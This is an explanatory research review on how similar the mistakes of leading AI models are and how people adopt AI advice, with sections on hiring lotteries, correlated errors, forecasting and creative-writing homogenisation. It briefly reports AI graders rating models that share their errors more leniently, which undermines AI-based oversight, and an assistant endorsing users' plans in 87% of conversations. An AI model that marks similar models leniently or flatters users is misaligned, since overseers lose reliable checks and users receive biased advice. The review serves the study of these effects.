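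A lottery for every place would sometimes favour a very weak candidate over an outstanding one, so Jain and colleagues also propose a partial lottery. Suppose an employer has 200 applicants and 50 interview places. It gives 25 places to the top 25 people and draws the other 25 from the next 50, with better odds for those ranked higher. If four employers rank people in the same way, the person in 60th place would normally miss out at all four. With the lottery, that person would have a roughly even chance at each and would miss out at all four only about 6% of the time. Each employer must hold its own draw, because a single draw by the vendor would shut out the same people everywhere.

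In their simulations with at least three employers, giving up about 2% of the expected benefit to employers could reduce the share of people whom every employer turns down by more than 20%. The loss is small because people near the cut-off are about equally promising. Jain and colleagues found much the same with real data on unemployed people in Switzerland, where they used models to predict who would stay out of work for at least a year. Only 63% of the people the models selected were out of work that long, compared with 44% of everyone in the data. Drawing half of the places by lottery from people near the cut-off lowered the models' success by 0.8%.

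Jain and colleagues also suggest using the lottery where models disagree. In one version, they trained 11 models on different samples of the data. Applicants selected by every model automatically got a place, and those selected by only some entered a lottery, with better odds if more models had chosen them. With one type of model, the lottery filled about a third of the places and lowered success by only 0.2%. They do not think the inconsistency of human recruiters would have the same effect, because recruiters' shared prejudices can concentrate bad outcomes on the same groups.

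Hedden and Raghavan are not convinced that fairness requires a lottery. They suggest that jobs should perhaps go to the people with the strongest claims. A lottery also doesn't create any more interview places. In the example, people ranked 26th to 50th would have had an interview at every employer without the lottery, but with it they share those places with the people ranked below them.

Employers also have a practical reason to use some randomness, whether or not they accept Broome's view of fairness. Bana advises them to let a random group of applicants past the first stage and see how they do. For an average position, pymetrics turns down about 1,000 people and recommends 1,400. Letting 50 of the 1,000 through would add less than 4% to the applications still in the running. Over many positions, it would show how often the test rejects people who would have been good at the job.

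## How similar the mistakes of leading AI models are

An employer that distrusts one hiring test can buy another, and a person who doubts one AI assistant's answer can ask another assistant. This only helps if the two make different mistakes. If the leading assistants mostly make the same mistakes, they could act as a single source that reaches far more people than any vendor of hiring tests.

### How many people ask, and about what

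OpenAI's ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of whom pay, according to a Bloomberg report cited in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). It reached a billion weekly users in under four years, while Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. These figures don't show ChatGPT's market share, because some of its users also consult rivals such as Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude.

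People increasingly use ChatGPT as a search engine. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with the head of ChatGPT's consumer product, puts the number of search-like questions ChatGPT receives at about 20% of Google's. These questions include some about health and finance that need current facts.

Many other requests have no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sorted 37,426 short English requests that people had sent to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. About 70% allowed more than one good answer. Of those, 58% asked for creative writing, 15% for ideas, and about 24% each for an explanation of a concept and for help learning a skill (a request could count in several categories). The range of requests has probably widened since then. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for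 more kinds of task the longer they have it.

As with search engines, this variety limits how many people any single wrong answer reaches. It protects less against a bias shared by many answers, such as overvaluing houses.

### Asking a second assistant

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether models from different companies make different mistakes. They used the published answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions on two leaderboards, one run by Stanford (HELM) and one by the company Hugging Face. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair had got wrong, and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer:

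| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, if picked at random | Same wrong answer, actual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

The random rates differ because HELM's questions have three wrong answers each, while most of Hugging Face's have nine. Nearly all pairs of models matched more often than the random rate.

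On HELM, two models from the same company matched only about 2 percentage points more often than equally accurate models from different companies. Accuracy mattered much more. Two models of average accuracy matched about 60% of the time, while two that were each one standard deviation above average matched about 74% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most models are free to download and many are variants of one another, accuracy mattered less than company or architecture. A shared company added about 7 points and a shared architecture about 8, while the same increase in accuracy added 5.

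Suppose someone asks a second AI assistant to check the first one's answer, and each assistant answers 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right 64% of the time and both would give the same wrong answer 1.3% of the time, so an answer they agreed on would be wrong only 2% of the time. Now suppose that both are wrong on 13% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, as on HELM. Both are then right 73% of the time and give the same wrong answer 7.8% of the time, so an answer they agree on is wrong about 10% of the time, half the 20% error rate of one assistant alone.

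Kim and colleagues' main measure covers only half of this problem. It shows how often two models pick the same wrong answer once both have erred, but not how often they err on the same questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combined the two in one measure:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

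The chance figure is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. In the example above it is 65.3%, and the actual agreement is 80.8%, so the similarity is 0.155/0.347, or about 0.45. Goel and colleagues also used the probability each model gave to every option, so two models that narrowly preferred different answers still counted as fairly similar.

They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets of questions. Questions whose official answers are wrong could explain part of this, because every model that answers such a question correctly will appear to make the same mistake. If three questions in a hundred have this flaw, they make up a small part of the errors of a model that misses 40 questions, but a third of the errors of a model that misses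 nine.

People can also ask one assistant to check another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' free-form answers without seeing the correct ones. The markers gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A marker that makes the same mistake as the model it is checking will accept the wrong answer as right. In one case, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right, and 67% of a larger Meta model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Meta model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%.

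### Twenty models read the same résumés

Kim and colleagues also tested a task closer to the hiring decisions in the previous section. Twenty models from five companies scored how well each of 60 résumés suited each of 30 jobs. The researchers rated a quarter of these pairs by hand and treated the difference between a model's score and their own as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between these errors was about 0.65. This figure is probably too high, because an unusual human rating shifts both models' errors in the same direction. For example, if a researcher rated a good résumé too harshly, both models would seem too generous.

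They then simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If every employer used the same model, 75% of applicants would get no interview. If 20 employers each chose at random, 0.3% would get none. If the 20 employers each used a different model, about 20% would get none. Using different models therefore gave many applicants another chance, though far fewer than independent decisions would have. Some of that 20% may have been unsuited to the job.

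In a version where each employer could hire only one person, employers using models made the worst hires when they all used the same one. Employers made the best hires when they used recent models from different companies. These models made more similar errors than a random selection of models did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the lost variety. Applicants who got a job were happiest with it when all employers used the same model, as Peng and Garg's theory of matching markets had predicted.

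### Nine judges worth about two

The models in those studies date from 2025 or earlier. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) is somewhat newer. It tested nine models from seven companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which their makers have since replaced with stronger ones. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted the majority's label as correct.

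The average error correlation between two models was 0.39. By the formula in the first section, nine judges with that correlation count as 2.2 independent ones, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. Kohli got between 2.0 and 2.5 independent judges on two other sets of language questions and on a task where the models chose the better of two chatbot answers. Spiro's forecasting study, covered in the next section, found a higher correlation of 0.77.

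All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model, and on two of the other tasks it was clearly worse than the best model. The majority vote was still more reliable when all nine models gave the same answer. It was wrong 9% of the time in those cases, compared with 37% when at least one model gave a different answer.

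Choosing judges from different companies instead of the same one lowered their average correlation only slightly, from 0.44 to 0.39. The most similar pair, Claude and Gemini, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60.

Kohli estimated that ten people would count as between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on the three language tasks, roughly twice as many as the nine models. This probably overstates people's independence, because Kohli drew ten labels at random for each pair of sentences instead of following individual annotators, so the estimate misses any habits that some annotators share. Kohli also counted an answer as an error whenever it differed from the human majority's. In about half of the cases where every model was wrong by this measure, the models labelled the pair a contradiction and most people didn't. The models may share a stricter definition of contradiction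 than the crowd's, which is not obviously a mistake.

### Hard questions can look like shared thinking

Two models will tend to fail the same hard questions even if they have nothing in common and neither has influenced the other. Suppose a test has 800 easy questions, which each model gets right 95% of the time, and 200 hard ones, which each gets right 20% of the time, and that their errors are otherwise unrelated. Both models score 80%. They are both wrong on two of the easy questions and 128 of the hard ones, or 130 in total. A baseline that considers only their overall accuracy predicts 0.2 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 40 shared errors. The error correlation is 0.56, which is higher than in Kohli's panel.

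Tempting wrong answers have the same effect. Suppose that models, when they err, pick one particular wrong option 75% of the time and each of the other two 12.5% of the time. Two unrelated models that both err will then pick the same wrong option 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 59% of the time, almost exactly the rate on HELM.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both leaderboards with this in mind. (Garg had also worked on the original study.) They used item response theory, which exam designers use to separate a student's ability from a question's difficulty. The probability that model j gets item i right is

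P(correct) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ),

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, and aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Jo and colleagues treated every answer option as a separate item, so the method also allows for tempting wrong answers. They then measured whether two models' remaining errors, beyond what ability and difficulty predicted, were still correlated.

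On HELM, most of the apparent similarity disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. On Hugging Face, it shrank, but some remained.

This does not prove that the models on HELM make mistakes independently. The method infers how difficult a question is from how often the models fail it. If all the models share a weakness, the questions that expose it will look hard, and the method will attribute the shared errors to difficulty. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess similarity, even though these models very probably have much of their training in common. The similarity appeared when the researchers added other companies' models, which failed on different questions. Similarly, 40 versions of one simple prediction method looked unrelated until the researchers added other methods for comparison.

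They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance which causes of agreement to treat as ordinary, include as wide a range of models as they can, and report whether the result holds under other reasonable baselines.

The difficulty of the questions may not fully explain why models make similar mistakes. When Jo and colleagues allowed for two kinds of ability instead of one among the models on Hugging Face, the models fell into two clusters. These clusters mostly reflected who had developed the models, rather than talent for different subjects such as mathematics and reading, which could have been an ordinary difference in skill. On HELM, a single kind of ability described the models well, so the question remains unresolved there.

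Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about each pair of sentences. If the nine models had made their mistakes independently, their majority verdict would have been right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points above the actual result. Difficulty for people accounted for only about 7% of that gap, or between 13% and 34%, depending on the task, with finer categories of difficulty. So the models tended to fail together on questions that people did not find especially hard. Different questions may be hard for models than for people, or the models may have learned the same mistakes. These data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

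If two assistants give a patient the same wrong answer about a drug, the second opinion doesn't help, whether they were wrong because the question was hard or because their training was similar. The cause does matter for fixing the problem, since a differently trained model could avoid a mistake that came from training but might fail just as often on a hard question.

The opposite worry is that equally accurate models disagree too much, so that a person's outcome depends on which one a lender or employer happens to use. Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested both possibilities with 50 language models, six prediction tasks and four versions of the prompt, and concluded that each was partly right. The models were similar, but they rarely all turned down the same person. One lenient or erratic model is enough to prevent rejection by all of them. Such rejection is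 also more likely when each model accepts fewer people, which helps explain why Kim and colleagues found more exclusion when employers interviewed only a quarter of applicants.

### Different answers from the same assistant

Two people who look up the same house on Zillow see the same estimate, but two who ask ChatGPT about it may get different answers. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word or part of a word and then drawing one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws the less likely ones.

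This randomness makes an assistant's answers look more independent than they are. Suppose a house is worth $370,000, but without information about its damp basement, an assistant gives answers that average $400,000 and typically vary by $20,000. Averaging a hundred answers, whether they come from a hundred buyers or from one buyer asking repeatedly, reduces the random error to only about $2,000. The $30,000 overestimate remains, because averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the answers share. Someone who took the answers for independent opinions would conclude that the house was worth $400,000, give or take a few thousand.

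Kohli's results are consistent with this. When the nine models answered with more randomness, they still counted as 2.2 judges. New wording and a different order of options made no difference either, and asking the models to reason step by step reduced the number to 1.9. Like the hiring lotteries in the previous section, randomness can still help job applicants near a cut-off, because someone who fails at one employer may pass at the next even if both use the same model.

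AI models also tend to give similar answers to open-ended requests. Jiang and colleagues collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 such requests, using settings that allow a lot of randomness. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, so switching models often added little variety. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our", and two of Alibaba's models wrote the same motto for a self-help page.

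*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that a similarity score of 0.8 is hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues had compared it with answers to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. The current version of their paper acknowledges that this is not a matched baseline. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs with different ideas typically score about 0.7, and that 20% to 32% of them exceed 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8, using a sampling method meant to increase variety. The excess similarity is real, but much smaller than a comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

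The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time, which most models answered by comparing time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and the river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers, compared with about 90% in the original study's data. However, answers about time were among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and the river is a very old human metaphor. No one knows whether people would choose it less often. The team tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that AI had written most of them.

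Telling the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid whatever most models would say, reduced the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers. The number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase. Prompts therefore seem to change how a model writes, and how often it uses its most common idea, more easily than they change which questions it gets wrong.

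Personalisation may be more useful than randomness or rewording. An assistant may have access to earlier conversations or saved preferences, which work like a longer prompt. If a buyer has mentioned the damp basement, the assistant can use private information that a published estimate lacks, so its answer will differ, for good reason, from those given to other people. Kohli and Schaeffer and colleagues changed the wording of requests but not the facts about the person asking, so their results do not show how much variety personalisation adds. Personalisation also cannot correct an error that the assistant repeats to everyone, such as a wrong estimate of what repairing a damp basement costs.

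### Why the models might be alike

Models from competing companies learn from much of the same public text, so shared training data is an obvious possible cause of their similar mistakes. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and three colleagues, 2022) tested this on smaller prediction systems. When the systems shared more training data, the same people reliably got bad outcomes from more of them. Building systems on the same underlying model had mixed effects. The experiment shows that shared data can cause shared failures, but it did not measure how much shared data contributes to the similarity between today's assistants.

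Companies also tune assistants after the initial training, often by rewarding answers that people rate highly. If raters everywhere prefer similar answers, this could push different models towards the same style and opinions. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) found that models' output was much less varied than the data available for a task. For example, a model might write only positive reviews of books that had divided readers. Kim and colleagues report that this narrowing was greater in models tuned on human ratings. It wasn't always harmful, since the models also wrote efficient code more consistently.

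Goel and colleagues likewise found that the link between accuracy and similar mistakes was stronger in models tuned to follow instructions. This is weaker evidence about the effect of human ratings, because developers can also do this tuning with written examples. Architecture seems to matter less, since models with an alternative design did not clearly make different mistakes.

The third possible cause is training on other models' output. Developers use text written by one model to train another, and AI-written text also ends up in data collected from the web. Both could pass errors from model to model. Jiang and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models resemble OpenAI's, but they did not test it or determine the cause.

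Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Two of Meta's models, one built on the other, gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. The Google and Writer models presumably have something in common, but companies disclose little about training, so outsiders can't tell whether the two share training data, one was trained on the other's output, or both use the same underlying model.

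To separate these causes, a developer could train several otherwise identical models and change one factor at a time, such as the source of the human ratings. Any such test would be difficult because, as Goel and colleagues point out, no one yet knows how to make a model less like the others without also making it less capable. A weaker model makes different mistakes partly because it makes more of them.

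## Whether people adopt an AI assistant's judgment

When AI models make similar mistakes, they do little harm if users check the answers against what they know and discard the bad ones. How much people rely on an assistant therefore matters as much as how similar the assistants are. To measure the harm, researchers have to track both how accurate individuals are and how much their judgments differ, because advice can make people more accurate while also making their judgments more alike.

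### Forecasters before and after ChatGPT

The website Metaculus combines people's estimates of the probability of future events into a community forecast. Spiro, whose forecasting study came up in the previous section, gave 568 of the site's resolved yes-or-no questions to three 2024 models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, so by the formula in the first section, the three count as about 1.2 independent sources. All three overestimated the probability that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data, so Spiro recalculated the correlation without the 154 questions that all three had got right with near certainty, and it was 0.78.

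The outcomes here create some correlation between errors on their own, as the hard questions did in the previous section's example. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who both give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads will have identical errors every time, even though neither has made a mistake. So 1.2 probably understates somewhat how independent the three models are.

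To test whether people had adopted the models' errors, Spiro used 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. For each, he compared the last community forecast before that month with the first one after 1 February 2023. The community had moved towards the models' forecasts (correlation 0.20), but it had also moved towards the truth, as forecasters do when news comes in. After Spiro allowed for that, the community had moved 2.3% of the way towards the models' forecasts, which is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.36). If the models' forecast were 20 percentage points above the community's, the community would have moved up by about half a point.

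The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small. If one forecaster in five had moved a third of the way towards the models, the average forecast would have moved by 0.067, which is within the study's margin of error, which extends to 0.073. Metaculus also uses a weighted median, which a minority of forecasters may hardly affect. The study looked at an early period, and ChatGPT in February 2023 was much weaker than the models in the study, so forecasters who copied ChatGPT would not necessarily have moved towards those models.

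Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled. Their community forecast had an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models, which had no access to news. The forecasters had little reason to defer to an assistant, so the result is weak evidence about other people.

In a third study, Spiro compared the topics on which people and models went wrong. Before ChatGPT's launch, both overestimated the chances of technological events by about 25 percentage points, and their biases across five topics had a correlation of 0.87. After the launch the correlation was −0.28, though a change of this size could easily be chance. Spiro suggests that the models learned existing human biases from their training data. If so, an assistant would tend to confirm its users' mistakes instead of giving them new ones. But the technology figures are based on 16 questions before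 the launch and eight after it. People and models were also judged against the same outcomes, so both would look too optimistic if unusually few of those events happened.

### Better forecasters, but not always a better crowd

A randomised experiment can show more directly how an assistant affects people's forecasts. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 people to forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, such as the number of commercial flights on the last day of 2023. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo instructed to follow good forecasting practice. Another could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar things had happened before. The control group had an older model that gave no forecasts.

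The table gives errors relative to how much errors varied in the control group. One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, seems to have confused many participants, so the last two rows exclude it.

| | Control | Good assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average individual error, all questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Group error, all questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
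| Average individual error, without Bitcoin | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Group error, without Bitcoin | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Both assistants made individuals more accurate, and errors varied less between people on all six questions. The good assistant did not increase the group's error. Excluding the Bitcoin question, the biased assistant lowered the average person's error by about 30% but nearly doubled the group's error. When asked directly, it gave forecasts that were too high on all six questions, by between 13% and 471%, and errors that everyone shares do not cancel out across the group.

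The theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence for it is fragile. Schoenegger and colleagues excluded the Bitcoin question only after seeing the results, and when it is included, the group with the biased assistant did best. They conclude that the data show no consistent damage to the crowd's forecasts. It is also not entirely clear from their description whether the group error is the error of the median forecast or the median of people's individual errors, and only the first measures what a crowd knows collectively.

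### Labels, stories and donations

People can rely on AI much more when a question has no clear right answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) hired 410 people to label the themes in quotes from community conversations, mostly about Covid-19 and vaccines in New York. Five people labelled each quote, and some of them saw a model's suggested labels. A majority of the five chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when they saw no suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they saw GPT-4's suggestions. The share that all five chose rose from 8% to as much as 38% when the labels were already highlighted on the screen.

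GPT-4's suggestions changed what a researcher would conclude from the conversations. The number of quotes about vaccination that counted as "basing decisions on data" was four without the suggestions and 19 with them. The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better, because its score for agreement with human labels rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the humans had seen its suggestions first. The labels used to check GPT-4 had been influenced by GPT-4, just as a sale price used to check a Zestimate may have been influenced by the Zestimate.

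Writing experiments have found a similar loss of variety. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023), people's argumentative essays were more alike when they wrote with InstructGPT, a model tuned on human feedback, but not when they wrote with GPT-3, which lacked that tuning. The sentences people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before, so the similarity came from the text they accepted from the model. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that readers rated stories written with AI ideas as more creative, but that the stories resembled each other more. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes the same pattern in two other studies, one on essays and one on brainstorming.

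The largest recent experiment tested what part of the work people hand over. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, had 2,250 people write very short stories or propose hypotheses, for example about why the stars might be disappearing one by one. In a smaller follow-up on hypotheses, 150 people could choose whether to accept help from GPT-5.4. The table compares each group, including those who declined, with people who had no AI:

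| Help on offer | Accepted it | Variety of answers | Quality | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finished answer to copy | 50% | −16% | +24% | −40% |
| A draft to edit | 53% | −6% | +3% | −21% |
| Ideas to write from | 67% | +5% | −5% | −12% |

When people wrote the final answer themselves, their answers stayed varied but improved little. Copying the model's answer saved the most time and gave the best answers. In another test, judges sorted sets of 20 answers by the idea they expressed. They found an average of 7.5 different hypotheses in sets from people working alone and 1.8 in sets copied from the model.

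Variety fell by 16% in a group in which half the people copied the same model, and the loss grows quickly as more people do so. Two answers are especially alike only if both come from the AI, which is true of a quarter of all pairs at 50% adoption. Suppose two AI answers differ a third as much as two human answers, while an AI answer and a human one differ as much as two human answers. Variety then falls by about 17% at 50% adoption, close to the observed 16%, but by 54% at 90% adoption. A study done early in adoption can therefore understate the eventual loss.

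The loss of variety also depends on everyone getting the same model with the same instructions. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment with ten AI personas, and suggested that this uniformity caused the loss. Nguyen and colleagues similarly found that answers copied from a mixture of models and personas were about 95% as varied as human ones. Personas may help less with factual questions, since rewording a request hardly changes which questions a model gets wrong.

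Variety can also recover over time. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) followed networks that produced stories over many rounds. Variety fell steadily in the AI-only networks, but the networks that mixed people and AI ended with the most varied stories.

People sometimes welcome an AI assistant's advice without measurably changing their decision. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, studied 572 people, some of whom acted as advisers. The others decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Those who discussed it with ChatGPT rated their adviser as far more trustworthy and convincing than those who talked to another person. They gave £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice, but these differences were not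 statistically significant. The data are compatible with the assistant lowering donations by up to about £10.

The assistant had adapted to its users. When the researchers asked the same model directly how to split the money, it gave all £97 to charity 20 times out of 20. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as human advisers suggested. It endorsed the user's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. The amount people had in mind beforehand explained about two thirds of the variation in what they finally gave, so most of the differences between people remained.

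Evidence from outside the laboratory is scarcer. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study by Riedl and Bogert of 52,000 chess players who used AI to analyse their games. Their play improved, but they converged on similar opening moves. Chess programs are not general-purpose assistants, and they are far stronger than any human, so these players had good reason to follow the advice.

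### How large a shared error has to be

Following a much more accurate assistant can be sensible even if it makes everyone's judgments alike. Suppose a hundred buyers are valuing a house. Without an assistant, each is typically off by $40,000. With one, they all adopt its estimate but make personal adjustments, whose errors are typically $10,000 and unrelated to each other. If b is the assistant's error on this house, which all the buyers share, then a buyer's expected squared error is b² + 10,000², and the expected squared error of the group's average is b² + 10,000²/100.

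| | Typical error of one buyer | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant, unrelated errors | $40,000 | $4,000 |
| No assistant, error correlation 0.2 | $40,000 | $18,200 |
| Assistant, shared error of $0 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Assistant, shared error of $10,000 | $14,100 | $10,000 |
| Assistant, shared error of $20,000 | $22,400 | $20,000 |
| Assistant, shared error of $40,000 | $41,200 | $40,000 |

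A single buyer does better by following the assistant unless its error exceeds about $38,700. For the group's average, the threshold depends on how independent the buyers' own errors were. If those errors were unrelated, the diverse group does better once the assistant's error exceeds about $3,900. If they had a correlation of 0.2, the assistant's error has to exceed about $18,200.

More generally, suppose people without the assistant have error variance σ² and error correlation ρ, and the personal adjustments of those who follow it have variance τ². The ranking of the two averages reverses when

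b² = σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/N] − τ²/N.

In a very large group, this comes to b = σ√ρ, or about $17,900 in the example. People lose less by following the same source if they were less independent beforehand.

When the assistant's shared error is between $18,200 and $38,700, following the assistant makes each buyer's estimate more accurate but makes the average of their estimates less accurate. Which limit matters depends on whether people's judgments are combined. If a hundred patients each ask whether two drugs are safe together, nobody averages their opinions, so each patient is better off with the more accurate source and the upper limit matters. The lower limit matters for a market price, a jury's verdict or a community forecast, because these all combine people's judgments. Users can't tell how large the shared error is in a particular case, but an organisation that records both sets of estimates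 and later learns the truth can measure its typical size.

### Answering before looking

People have to write down their own answer before they see the assistant's, so that both estimates are recorded and the assistant's answer doesn't become their reference point. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four products, with an AI summary of customer reviews and the reviews themselves in varying order. The researchers had rewritten some real summaries to reverse their meaning, so these conflicted with the reviews. Whichever source people saw first tended to anchor their opinion. Reviews could still change the opinion of someone who had read the summary first, but a summary had much less effect on someone who had already read the reviews. People often underestimated how much the summary had influenced them, so asking users is a poor way to find out whether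 they rely on AI.

This experiment tested the order of two outside sources, not the effect of writing down one's own view first. People who commit to an answer first may hold on to it too firmly. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfake videos. People adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it correctly contradicted their own, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong.

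Berger and colleagues propose that people should not have to judge the advice at all. One person and the AI each answer without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that is the decision. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, decides between them. In effect this is a majority vote of three, without the expense of asking the third judge when the first two agree. If each person is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, and their errors are unrelated, the procedure is right with probability

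ha + h²(1−a) + (1−h)ah.

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second person sides with them, and where only the AI is right and the second person sides with it. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time, the final answer is right 82.6% of the time, which is better than either alone. But if the AI's accuracy is above about 84.5%, accepting its answer without asking anyone is more accurate.

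In the real data, this procedure beat giving people AI advice in all ten datasets, by an average of about 4.5 percentage points. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements in which the AI was right, twice the rate at which people adopted correct advice. The procedure requires a second opinion in 22% to 49% of cases. The researchers paired judgments that people had already made, so the study doesn't show how the procedure would work in a busy clinic. The procedure also did worse than AI advice with explanations on one task, detecting fake hotel reviews, at which people on their own were barely better than chance.

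When the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, and the procedure was about 12 percentage points less accurate than giving people the AI's advice directly. Cases that mislead the AI seem to mislead many people too. The procedure is more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time, but it would do little to stop an error that the same AI makes in every hospital.

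Writing down an answer first also records when a person doesn't know, which advice can easily hide. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who had access to AI advice almost stopped choosing to suspend judgment, although the advice was usually wrong. When people were paid for accuracy, they asked for advice less, admitted ignorance somewhat more often and answered more accurately, but they still suspended judgment far less than people without AI. This is unusually deferential, because people usually move only about a third of the way towards another person's advice. An organisation that wants to know which cases its staff find uncertain should therefore ask them before the assistant's answer appears.

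### Asking several assistants

A second assistant helps less than its accuracy suggests, because the leading models share many of their mistakes. Using several assistants may also affect people differently from using one, since advisers that agree can pressure people to conform. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports experiments in which 348 people each made 50 predictions about someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater would want a second meeting. They answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answers. The advisers were simple prediction models, each right exactly 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

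Three advisers were better than one on two of the tasks. On income, final accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and on dating the median rose from 64% to 68%. There was no significant difference on reoffending, and five advisers did no better than three on any task. The effect of agreement was much larger:

| When the participant had disagreed with most of the three advisers | All three agreed | One dissented |
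|---|---|---|
| Income: switched to the majority's answer | 84% | 44% |
| Income: kept their own answer when it was right | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending: switched to the majority's answer | 56% | 28% |
| Reoffending: kept their own answer when it was right | 42% | 75% |
| Dating: switched to the majority's answer | 63% | 35% |
| Dating: kept their own answer when it was right | 32% | 65% |

Much of this was reasonable, because the advisers were right more often when they all agreed. But when a unanimous panel was wrong, it persuaded most people who had already committed to a correct answer to give it up. A single dissenter prevented this in most cases. Wider disagreement was less useful. When five advisers split three to two, participants' accuracy did not improve significantly on any task.

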